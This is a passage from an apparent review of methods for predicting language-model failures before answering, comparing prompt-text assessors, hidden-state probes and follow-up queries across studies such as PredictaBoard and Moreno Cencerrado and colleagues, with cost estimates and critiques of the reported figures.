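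The GloVe assessor ranks prompts slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, and for GPT-4o its AUROC falls to 0.40. This may be partly because withholding an easy benchmark leaves mostly harder prompts in the training data, so the assessor predicts more failures on the easy one. If Zhou and colleagues ranked the predictions for all withheld benchmarks together, the easy prompts would then rank too low. Averaged word embeddings apparently were not good enough features to outweigh this effect.

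GloVe is also a weak baseline because it predates modern language models, so the comparison does not show how demand ratings would perform against a current embedding model.

Demand ratings predict failures on new benchmarks less well for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For GPT-4o, the AUROC falls only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, from December 2024, it falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute these drops to gaps in their data. The 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and few of the prompts are hard enough to challenge the best models. The researchers expect wider coverage to bring results on new tasks up to the level of familiar ones, but they have not tested this. The shortage of hard prompts is probably worse for today's models, because o1 already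 answered 84% of the prompts correctly and a stronger model would leave even fewer failures to learn from.

The prompts were also cleaner than those users send to a deployed model, many of which are ambiguous or subjective. Before collecting the grades, Zhou and colleagues removed 16% of their original items because GPT-4o had given them the lowest mark for objectivity, clarity or the accuracy of the reference answer.

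### What the ratings cost

Training the demand-based assessor takes four seconds on a laptop processor. Training the fine-tuned LLaMA takes about 270,000 times as long, although on different hardware. These times exclude the demand ratings, which a language model has to produce for every new prompt.

Rating a prompt on one scale per request takes 18 requests to GPT-4o, each allowed up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, for a maximum of 18,000 tokens. In the same experiments, most target models were limited to 2,000 tokens and the reasoning models to 16,384. Rating a prompt can therefore take more computation than answering it. The assessor can still be worth using if a wrong answer would have serious consequences, or if one set of ratings guides the choice between many models.

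Zhou and colleagues assume that each benchmark is rated only once, which suits evaluation better than live traffic. They found that the six most informative scales predict failures about as well as all 19 features. Using only those six, an operator would need a third as many requests. Word counts and embeddings take almost no compute by comparison, so it matters how well they predict failures without such ratings.

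### What PredictaBoard found

*PredictaBoard* is a large test of those features that take less computation. Pacchiardi and colleagues used published grades on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions, many with ten options, in subjects from law to physics. The 41 target models were three versions of GPT-4o and 38 open models with between 410 million and 95 billion parameters.

Each model had twelve assessors, one for each combination of four feature types and three classifiers. The features were n-grams, Word2Vec, fastText and embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Two of the classifiers were logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights. The third, XGBoost, builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

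Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs scored close to random guessing in AUROC and to a constant prediction in Winkler's score, some slightly above and some below. Only a few did noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. None of the four kinds of features was consistently best. XGBoost had worse Winkler's scores than logistic regression, a sign of poor calibration.

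For the least accurate target models, no assessor beat the constant prediction, and richer features made the scores worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues infer that the classifiers were fitting noise. A weak model choosing among ten options probably gets many of its correct answers by luck, which no feature of the prompt can predict. For the more accurate models, richer features improved the scores, and the OpenAI embeddings did best.

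This is mildly encouraging for larger models, but predictability doesn't keep rising with accuracy. In the top cluster of models in *PredictaBoard*, the more accurate ones were somewhat less predictable. In *General Scales*, GPT-4o was the most predictable model, although o1 was more accurate.

An operator could safely accept far fewer prompts as the tolerance for errors became stricter. At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs accepted a good share of prompts, as expected given that the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every assessor at stricter tolerances.

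A simple calculation shows why an AUROC of 0.7 leads to such a collapse. Take a model with 75% accuracy, and suppose that the assessor's scores for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width, set far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.7. The operator could then accept these shares of prompts:

| Error tolerance | Perfect predictor | Predictor with AUROC 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 82% |
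| 10% | 83% | 24% |
| 5% | 79% | 3% |

These figures are illustrative, but they follow the same pattern as the results in *PredictaBoard*. A weak predictor can filter out enough failures to improve a decent model slightly, but it can't find a large group of prompts that is almost free of failures.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested the same assessors, without retraining, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult reasoning questions. They included only the 38 open models because they had no grades for GPT-4o on these questions. The assessors scored lower than before, and their calibration worsened most. The best pairs also differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so choosing an assessor by its results on familiar prompts does not guarantee good results elsewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that all their assessors, including those shared by several models, lost much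 of their predictive power on unfamiliar prompts.

On familiar prompts, the best AUROC in *PredictaBoard* was near 0.7, well below the 0.81 that simple GloVe embeddings reached in *General Scales*. The difference is probably due to the choice of prompts. *General Scales* mixes easy date arithmetic with olympiad mathematics, and an assessor can raise its AUROC by telling the two apart. The MMLU-Pro questions in *PredictaBoard* are more alike. An operator whose users all ask similar questions should therefore expect figures closer to those in *PredictaBoard*.

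### The case for reading only the text

Assessors can work only if the model's failures follow from features of the task, those features appear in the prompt's text, and past failures reveal which features matter.

There is good evidence that failure depends partly on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that each model's success rate generally fell as the level of each demand rose. For Llama 3.1 405B, the chance of success drops to one half at about level 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. The fall is steep for some demands, such as attention to detail, and much flatter for knowledge of social sciences, where the level predicts success poorly. But some failures have little to do with the task. The two oldest models in the study, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the prompt instead of answering it. Chance differences between runs can also cause much of the variation in outcomes,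 as Shi and Assunção's coding data showed.

Except for randomness in sampling, everything about a task that causes a failure must in some sense be in the text, because the target model receives nothing else. Extracting this information with little computation is difficult. A one-line number theory problem can look like a school exercise but require an ingenious idea, and a predictor may not detect this unless it partly solves the problem. A predictor that counts words can't do that, but GPT-4o can do some of it when it rates tasks step by step, which may be why its ratings remain more accurate on new benchmarks.

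*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a prompt's text helps predict failure, here meaning an unsafe response rather than a wrong answer. Broadwater and Broadwater sampled five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. For 4,923 prompts, all five responses were safe. They trained a classifier on the results of these runs, using embeddings and linguistic features of the prompts, and used it to rank those 4,923 by risk. Then they sampled another 150 responses to every prompt. Among the tenth ranked riskiest, 40.8% of prompts produced at least one unsafe response, compared with 16.0% of the 4,923 overall. Because these prompts all had the same record after five runs, the classifier could distinguish them only by their text.

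The effect was weaker for a second small model, Gemma 3n E4B, at 7.1% compared with 3.8%. An automated judge labelled the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

The experiment also supports the assumption that past failures help predict other failures. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five most similar prompts with known failures worked almost as well as the trained classifier. However, the record of failures was incomplete because five runs had missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail.

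Researchers disagree more about whether past failures help predict failures on new kinds of prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues took the decline on unfamiliar prompts in their 2024 experiments as a sign that language models lack general predictability. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to training data that covers too few combinations of demands. Their own results suggest that poor features also account for at least part of it, since replacing GloVe embeddings with demand ratings raised the average AUROC from 0.48 to 0.75 on the same target models and withheld benchmarks. The remaining gap to the 0.84 on familiar tasks could be due to the data, the ratings or the models themselves.

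### Changes in wording and failures on easy questions

The main difficulty for text-only predictors is that two prompts with the same meaning can get very different results. Pacchiardi and colleagues name this as a limitation of assessors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in one phrasing and 30% of the time in another. An assessor that relies mainly on meaning will predict about the same probability of success for both, say 0.6. If the two phrasings are equally common, 0.6 is right on average, but the expected Brier score is 0.09 higher than for a predictor that gives 0.9 and 0.3. Demand ratings are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to describe the task, not its phrasing.

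One reply is that wording is part of the text, so an assessor can in principle learn which phrasings cause trouble. Broadwater and Broadwater found Qwen's hidden failures almost as well with linguistic features alone as with their best combination of features. But they compared different prompts rather than rephrasings of one prompt, so their result supports this reply only indirectly. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply more generally that errors that look random may follow a pattern nobody has found yet. That is possible, but to learn such a pattern an assessor would need labels for many phrasings of the same question, and benchmarks usually contain only one.

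An operator can also remove some of the variation in wording by using software that inserts each user's request into a fixed template. If the developer collects labels under several phrasings of a question, the assessor can at least learn the average success rate for that question. A probe might do better, because a change in wording changes the hidden states it reads.

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model that succeeds on difficult prompts may still fail on easy ones in the same field. They examined the most extreme prediction errors from one of their best pairs of model and assessor, GPT-4o and a logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings. The five questions that GPT-4o failed despite the highest predicted chances of success were short, and many seemed straightforward. The five it answered correctly despite the lowest predicted chances were very long, and many were about law or engineering.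 They conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and that GPT-4o was at fault. The assessor may equally have been using length and subject as rough substitutes for difficulty, and ten examples are too few to tell.

Demand scales can explain some failures on questions that look easy to a person, since such questions can still score high on volume or atypicality. They can't explain all of them. Zhou and colleagues often estimated success rates well below 100% even where every demand was close to zero, especially for weak models. They suggest reading the success rate at near-zero demand as a model's basic reliability, which does not depend on the task. An assessor ranks the prompts behind these failures among the most likely to succeed, which is where failures most reduce the share of prompts that an operator can accept at a strict tolerance.

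When an assessor's confident prediction contradicts the grade, the reference answer may be wrong and is worth checking first. While cleaning their data, Zhou and colleagues had a person review 50 reference answers that GPT-4o had marked as surely inaccurate. The reviewer agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not tell in the rest.

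## Predictors that read the model's hidden states before it answers

A probe is a small classifier trained on the target model's hidden states. It may detect information that an assessor can't find in the text, such as whether the model has stored the fact needed to answer a question.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested a similar probe on older proprietary models from Anthropic, according to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Kadavath's team also fine-tuned models to predict their own success on a question without reference to any particular answer. These models did reasonably well but struggled with new kinds of tasks. The team released no code that others could adapt, and later researchers have mostly worked with open models.

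### How to train a probe

As with an assessor, the developer collects labels by running the target model on a set of prompts and grading its answers. The software also saves the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, which can reflect the whole prompt. Each prompt becomes a labeled point in a space that usually has thousands of dimensions, one for each number in the hidden state.

The simplest probe compares two averages. Let $\mu_1$ be the average hidden state of the prompts the model got right, $\mu_0$ the average of those it got wrong, and $\mu$ the midpoint between them. The difference of means gives a direction $w$, and a new hidden state $h$ gets a score for how far it lies along that direction:

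$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the model succeeded on prompts with hidden states (4, 6) and (6, 4) but failed on prompts with hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference $w$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and their midpoint is (3.5, 3). A new prompt at (4, 5) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2) and scores (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 1.9, which suggests a success. A prompt at (5, 1) scores (1.5 × 3 − 2 × 4)/5 = −0.7, which suggests a failure, even though its first number equals the average for successes.

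These scores are distances, which are enough to rank prompts and compute an AUROC, but an operator who wants probabilities has to convert them. Lugoloobi and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of a separate set of graded prompts.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also use logistic regression instead of the difference of means. Its formula has the same form as the assessor formula given earlier, with the hidden state in place of text features. Unlike a difference of means, logistic regression can give less weight to numbers in the hidden state that vary for reasons unrelated to success. But it has to fit thousands of weights, often to only a few hundred prompts, so some developers compress the hidden states first to avoid fitting chance patterns.

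The developer also has to choose which layer to probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes on early layers did poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle of the model. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Stopping the prefill at the best layer would save about half the computation on a rejected prompt in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one, though an earlier layer might do nearly as well.

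Trying many layers and reporting the one with the best test result makes a probe look better than it is, because some layers will do well by luck. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data and scoring the chosen probe once on unseen prompts.

### Probe, assessor and stated confidence compared

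Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They trained each probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and on five more datasets. The questions in Cities ask for the country a city is in, those in Notable People ask for a birth year, and those in Medals ask for the country that won an Olympic event. Math operations consists of simple arithmetic, and GSM8K of school math word problems. None of the questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses are rare.

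They compared the probe with two other predictors on the same test questions. One was an assessor, a logistic regression on OpenAI's text embeddings, trained on the same TriviaQA grades. For the other, stated confidence, they asked the target model for the percentage chance that it would answer the question correctly. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller and the larger Llama model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: assessor | Llama 3.1 8B: stated confidence | Llama 3.1 8B: probe | Llama 3.3 70B: assessor | Llama 3.3 70B: stated confidence | Llama 3.3 70B: probe |
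|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.502 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Notable People | 0.630 | 0.499 | 0.722 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Cities | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Math operations | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Medals | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.534 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

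On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beats the probe for five of the six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a stronger assessor with XGBoost, which beats the probe for all six by 0.03 to 0.11. An operator who has graded the model's answers to the same kind of prompts as the incoming ones may therefore gain nothing from reading hidden states, at least for trivia.

The order of the methods changes on new kinds of questions. Averaged over the six models, the probe reaches 0.84 on Cities and 0.75 on Notable People, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for the logistic-regression assessor. XGBoost does worse than logistic regression on both. On simple sums, the assessor ranks prompts worse than chance for five of the six models, while the probe, trained only on trivia, averages 0.83.

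Stated confidence is the best predictor in two cases, both for Llama 3.3 70B. It scores 0.913 on simple sums, compared with 0.835 for the probe, but only 0.598 on GSM8K. For the smaller models, it is often close to chance. Results from one large model can't establish a trend, but they are a reason to repeat the comparison on current models.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe generalises better than both alternatives on every new dataset except GSM8K. Their figures don't quite support this, since there are also exceptions on the sums for Llama 3.3 70B and on Medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the assessor scores 0.622 and the probe 0.586.

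No method predicts success on GSM8K well, and the best result for any model is 0.601. The worked examples in the prompt gave the final number without any steps, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. When allowed to reason before answering, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested solved 84%. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that write out their working.

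The hidden states do contain some information about failures on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K itself and used it as a yes-or-no classifier. Its accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50% for the probe trained on trivia (apparently with successes and failures weighted equally). The hidden-state values that separate right from wrong answers seem to differ between trivia and word problems.

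A difference-of-means probe needs few labels. Training on about 160 graded trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer questions. Training on more trivia questions didn't help the probe on GSM8K, where its AUROC stayed near chance at every sample size.

Some of the models answered some questions with "I don't know", and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded those answers as failures. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below those of questions the models attempted and got wrong. For Mistral 7B on the Notable People dataset, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The scores behave like a measure of confidence, but they also track how famous the person is, which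 someone could look up without running the model.

### Mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on mathematics and code, so the probes did not have to generalize from trivia questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.84 for two small Qwen mathematics models and 0.85 for OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B.

Probes also transferred between some sets of mathematics problems. A probe trained on MATH predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on GSM8K with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73, depending on how much reasoning the model did. At the medium reasoning setting, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.63 for a probe trained on GSM8K itself. The same transfer failed for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, where the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

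Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained two simple assessors for comparison. One uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to those that are rare in other prompts. The other uses only the prompt's length. On single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe averaged 0.84 over three mathematics sets, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. But on single answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model of the same size, length scored 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

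Word counts are much stronger predictors on code. Lugoloobi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and counted a problem as solved if any of five programs passed. For two small Qwen coding models, the probe scored about 0.90 and word counts around 0.85. For the Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, word counts did slightly better than the probe.

Di Cicco reports one of the stronger results on code. He gave 444 LiveCodeBench tasks to Qwen3-4B, which solved 40% at the first attempt. A logistic-regression probe on the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would solve with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random train-test splits, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

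He then tested how much of the probe's performance came from prompt length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, he fitted a straight line to predict it from prompt length and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

The tasks also come in easy, medium and hard tiers, which Di Cicco did not control for. Suppose the tiers are equally large and the model solves 80% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, which averages to the same 40%. A predictor that used only the tier would then have an AUROC of 0.85. The probe may detect more than whether a task is easy or hard, but a comparison with prompt length can't show that. Di Cicco did not control for wording either, and the word-count results of Lugoloobi and colleagues on the same benchmark suggest that it matters.

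Di Cicco also limited each program to 1,024 tokens. Some failures may therefore have come from reaching that limit, which is easier to predict than an error in logic. The study covers one small model, so its figures may not apply to current coding models that reason at length and run their own tests.

### What happens when the model reasons for longer

Lugoloobi and colleagues varied how much GPT-OSS-20B reasoned by using its low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. They sampled five answers per problem and counted a success if the most common answer was right. As effort rose, the model's accuracy on MATH increased from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's average AUROC over three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high.

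The average hides large differences between the datasets:

| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (2,975 problems, not in the average) | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

The probe does not weaken on MATH. Its AUROC falls most on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them (93%), so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked only two failures. The declines on GSM8K and on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are smaller but are measured on far more problems, so some weakening is probably real.

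Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the hidden states but in a form that a linear probe can't read. Their evidence is that a small neural network, used as a non-linear probe, averages 0.76 at high effort. That average also depends on the two AIME failures, which the network happened to rank well. On MATH and GSM8K, the network scored 0.82 and 0.61, worse than the linear probe.

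A simpler explanation, which Miftakhova and Zaytsev gave for longer answers, is that more of the outcome depends on what the model has yet to write. The stable result on MATH is evidence against a general decline, but these experiments did not include today's frontier models, which reason for longer and fail less often.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to decide which model should handle each problem. They had five options: GPT-OSS-20B at three effort levels and two smaller models. For each problem $x$, the software chooses the option $i$ with the highest value of

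$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda \hat c_i$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate of the chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this reached 92.1% accuracy for \$12.56, including the cost of passing every problem through every model. GPT-OSS-20B at high effort reached 92.0% for \$40.

Most of the saving of almost 70% comes from avoiding the high setting, and that doesn't require a probe. Using medium effort for every problem gave 91.4% for \$11.78. On GSM8K, using one of the small models for every problem was as accurate as the probe-based choice and cost slightly less.

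### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A prompt can be hard for people and easy for a model. The AMC problems allow a direct comparison because each has a difficulty score based on the results of many secondary-school students. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict how often the model solves each problem. They evaluated both sets with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and true orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

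| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

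A model's hidden states predict which problems students find hard better than they predict which problems the model itself will fail. One reason may be the quality of the labels. The student scores draw on many people, while the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from only five attempts per problem. At high effort the model also solves 84% of the AMC problems, so many of them have the same perfect record and no predictor can rank them. Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remains for Qwen, whose success rates come from 50 attempts.

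More reasoning barely affects how well the probe predicts difficulty for humans, which suggests that the hidden states still contain roughly as much information about the problem. But the model fails on different problems when it reasons more. The correlation between the difficulty the probe predicts for the model and the students' difficulty scores falls from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort. GPT-OSS-20B also writes longer reasoning on problems that students find hard, even when it reliably solves them, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor sign of failure.

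This makes human difficulty ratings less useful to operators as models improve. At every effort level, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on the AMC problems better than the student scores did, so it must be using something other than human difficulty. That could still be a feature of the problems that makes them hard for most language models.

### Does a probe read the model or the question?

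Hidden states contain a lot of information about the question, such as its subject, length and obscurity. If most language models fail on questions about obscure people, a probe that detects obscurity will predict failures well without using anything specific to the target model. An operator may not mind this while the incoming prompts stay the same. But a good assessor could then predict those failures as well without access to hidden states, and the probe would miss failures specific to the target.

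Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that their probes detect something in the model, because the probes generalize to new datasets better than the assessors do. This is some evidence, but the probes differ from the assessors both in using a language model's hidden states instead of an OpenAI embedding and in taking those states from the target model. OpenAI embeddings may generalize less well than the hidden states of any language model, whether or not it is the target.

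*Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a hidden state into a public part, which any model that processes the question could supply, and a private part specific to one model. To tell them apart, a researcher trains one probe on the target's hidden states and, as a control, another on a different model's hidden states for the same questions. Both probes predict the target's grades. If the control probe predicts them just as well, the comparison gives no evidence that the target's states contain private information.

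A tie on a whole dataset is still hard to interpret. When two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, information that predicts one model's failures also helps predict the other's, so information specific to one model could go unnoticed. Questions on which the models disagree test for this better.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses a different control, comparing probes with several predictors that use only the question. These predictors use its words, simple measures such as its length, its subject area and, in the most demanding version, a person's judgement of how difficult it should be. He credits the hidden states only with the probe's lead over the best of these predictors. His set of 784 questions includes obscure facts from before the models' training data ended, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting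 recent dates.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states added almost nothing to what text-based predictors achieved, though the probe would have looked successful without that comparison. Its accuracy in predicting whether the model would answer correctly was 2.4 percentage points above that of the best text-based predictor, a difference within the variation between test runs. On the obscure questions, it was 2.5 points below.

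The probe's lead was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it was 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, and on TriviaQA it was about twice Qwen's. Size does not explain the difference, because the lead for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei points to training instead. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it directly. If it is right, the value of hidden states depends on how a developer trained the model, and an operator can't infer it from the model's size.

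Probes may also get part of their score by predicting refusals when a study grades refusals as failures, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do. Kazei found that hidden states separated coming refusals from wrong answers much better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for refusals mostly detected that the model was about to open with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". In Kazei's Llama results, about 83% of the probe's lead remained after he removed refusals from the test, so refusals were not the main factor there.

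He also changed the hidden states directly. On 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had previously failed, adding enough of the refusal direction raised the share of answers that began with a refusal phrase from 10% to 97%, although only 30% of the full answers were refusals. Shifting the states along the correctness direction had no comparable effect. That direction may therefore reflect whether the model has the fact without controlling whether the model produces it, but a probe can still use it to predict failures.

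Comparing several answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a factor, but it can't be used to test a probe that reads only the prompt. The hidden state is the same before every answer, so the probe gives them all the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes the comparison early in the reasoning instead. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. At least some of the information about a particular run seems to appear only after the model has started to write.

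Grading errors can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studies probes that judge an answer after the model has written it, and finds that rough automatic grading can create an apparent signal in the hidden states that persists even on other data. The same could happen with probes used before the model answers. For example, if a grader rejects correct answers to questions about dates because it expects one format, the probe will learn to predict failure on those questions.

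### Follow-up questions instead of hidden states

A customer who cannot see a closed model's hidden states can still ask it more questions. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let the target model answer, then ask it roughly 50 follow-up questions such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and record the probability it gives to "yes" each time. A linear classifier trained on previously graded answers uses these probabilities and a few other confidence measures to predict whether the answer is right.

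Follow-up questions had a higher AUROC than a linear classifier on hidden states in 12 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven datasets and three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, follow-up questions scored 0.95 and hidden states 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. On a hate-speech dataset, hidden states had the higher AUROC for all three models, with 1.00 against 0.79 for the largest. Neither method did much better than guessing on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

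This weakens the case for internal access when an operator can wait for the answer. It is much less relevant to predicting failures in advance, because the follow-up questions check a finished answer. Sam and colleagues also measured the model's confidence before it had seen its answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, this earlier confidence had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.85 for a single confidence question after the answer and 0.95 for the full method. Most of the advantage therefore comes from having an answer to judge.

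The responses to follow-up questions need not reflect self-knowledge either. When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, the model's responses still helped predict whether its answer was right, though usually less well. The classifier uses any pattern that correlates with errors, whether or not a "yes" reflects the model's confidence.

The results were also weaker on the closed models, where the method is most needed. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and for each a method based on repeated sampling did slightly better. On GSM8K, follow-up questions did best of the methods tested, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.73. Both models are now old, and the experiments do not show how well the method works on current reasoning models.

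Each prediction requires the model to answer in full and then respond to a batch of extra questions. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, asking all 50 extra questions took about 0.9 seconds per prompt, while asking five to ten took less than 0.2 seconds and still gave an AUROC of about 0.90. If a provider does not reveal token probabilities, the customer has to estimate each one by repeating the same question. Sam and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 in a test with GPT-3.5, but it multiplies the number of queries. By comparison, a probe adds only a multiplication and a sum to the prefill.

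## How much training a predictor needs, and what works with none

A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Most of the work comes earlier, when the developer runs the target model on the training prompts and grades its answers.

### What a set of labels costs

The developer pays for prompts (usually with reference answers), runs of the target model, grading and fitting. After an update to the target model, the developer can reuse the prompts but has to repeat the other steps. With $n$ prompts, $k$ answers per prompt and $R$ rounds of fitting (the first one and every refit), the total cost is

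$$C = n\,c_{\text{prompt}} + R\,\bigl[\,n k\,(c_{\text{run}} + c_{\text{grade}}) + c_{\text{fit}}\,\bigr]$$

*Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an average fitting time of 4.4 seconds for a predictor trained on 500 prompts. The other durations in the table below are assumptions: two minutes for a person to write a reference answer, five seconds for the model to answer and 30 seconds for a person to grade the model's answer.

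| | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 500 reference answers | 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Running the target model | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours |
| Grading by hand | 4.2 hours | 41.7 hours |
| Fitting the predictor | 4.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Each refit after a model update | 4.9 hours | 48.6 hours |

Fitting the predictor is a negligible part of the work in both columns. If the answers are short, a program can grade them in a fraction of a second, and the main recurring work is running the model. This takes longer for a model that reasons at length. At three minutes per answer, 5,000 answers take 250 hours to generate. Running many prompts in parallel shortens the wait but not the total generation time.

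Fitting can outweigh the runs when the predictor is itself a large model, such as the fine-tuned LLaMA assessor in *General Scales*.

A predictor also needs more labeled prompts as the target model improves, because it has to learn from failures and they become rarer. A developer who wants 100 failures needs about 250 prompts if the model fails on 40% of them, 2,000 if it fails on 5% and 10,000 if it fails on 1%. The opposite problem is less common, but Mi and colleagues found that some very small models got every test question wrong, which left no successes for a classifier to compare with the failures.

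### Ten answers per prompt instead of one

For each prompt, Miftakhova and Zaytsev train their probes to predict the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong. They call this share a soft target. If seven answers are wrong, the target is 0.7.

Their probe also differs from those in the previous section. It doesn't read only the last token's hidden state but takes a weighted average over all the prompt's tokens:

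$$\bar h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot h_i}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ at one layer. The learned vector $q$ determines which tokens get the most weight. A logistic regression then turns $\bar h$ into a probability of failure. Miftakhova and Zaytsev call this an attention probe.

Training used only 8,456 prompts from SQuAD, a small part of the dataset, because sampling answers for all of it would have been too expensive. Soft targets required ten answers per prompt, or 84,560 from each target model. Across three datasets and five models, the training prompts alone needed just over a million answers.

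The table shows the AUROC for predictions made before the answer, averaged over the five models. The linear probe gives all tokens equal weight and reads the last layer.

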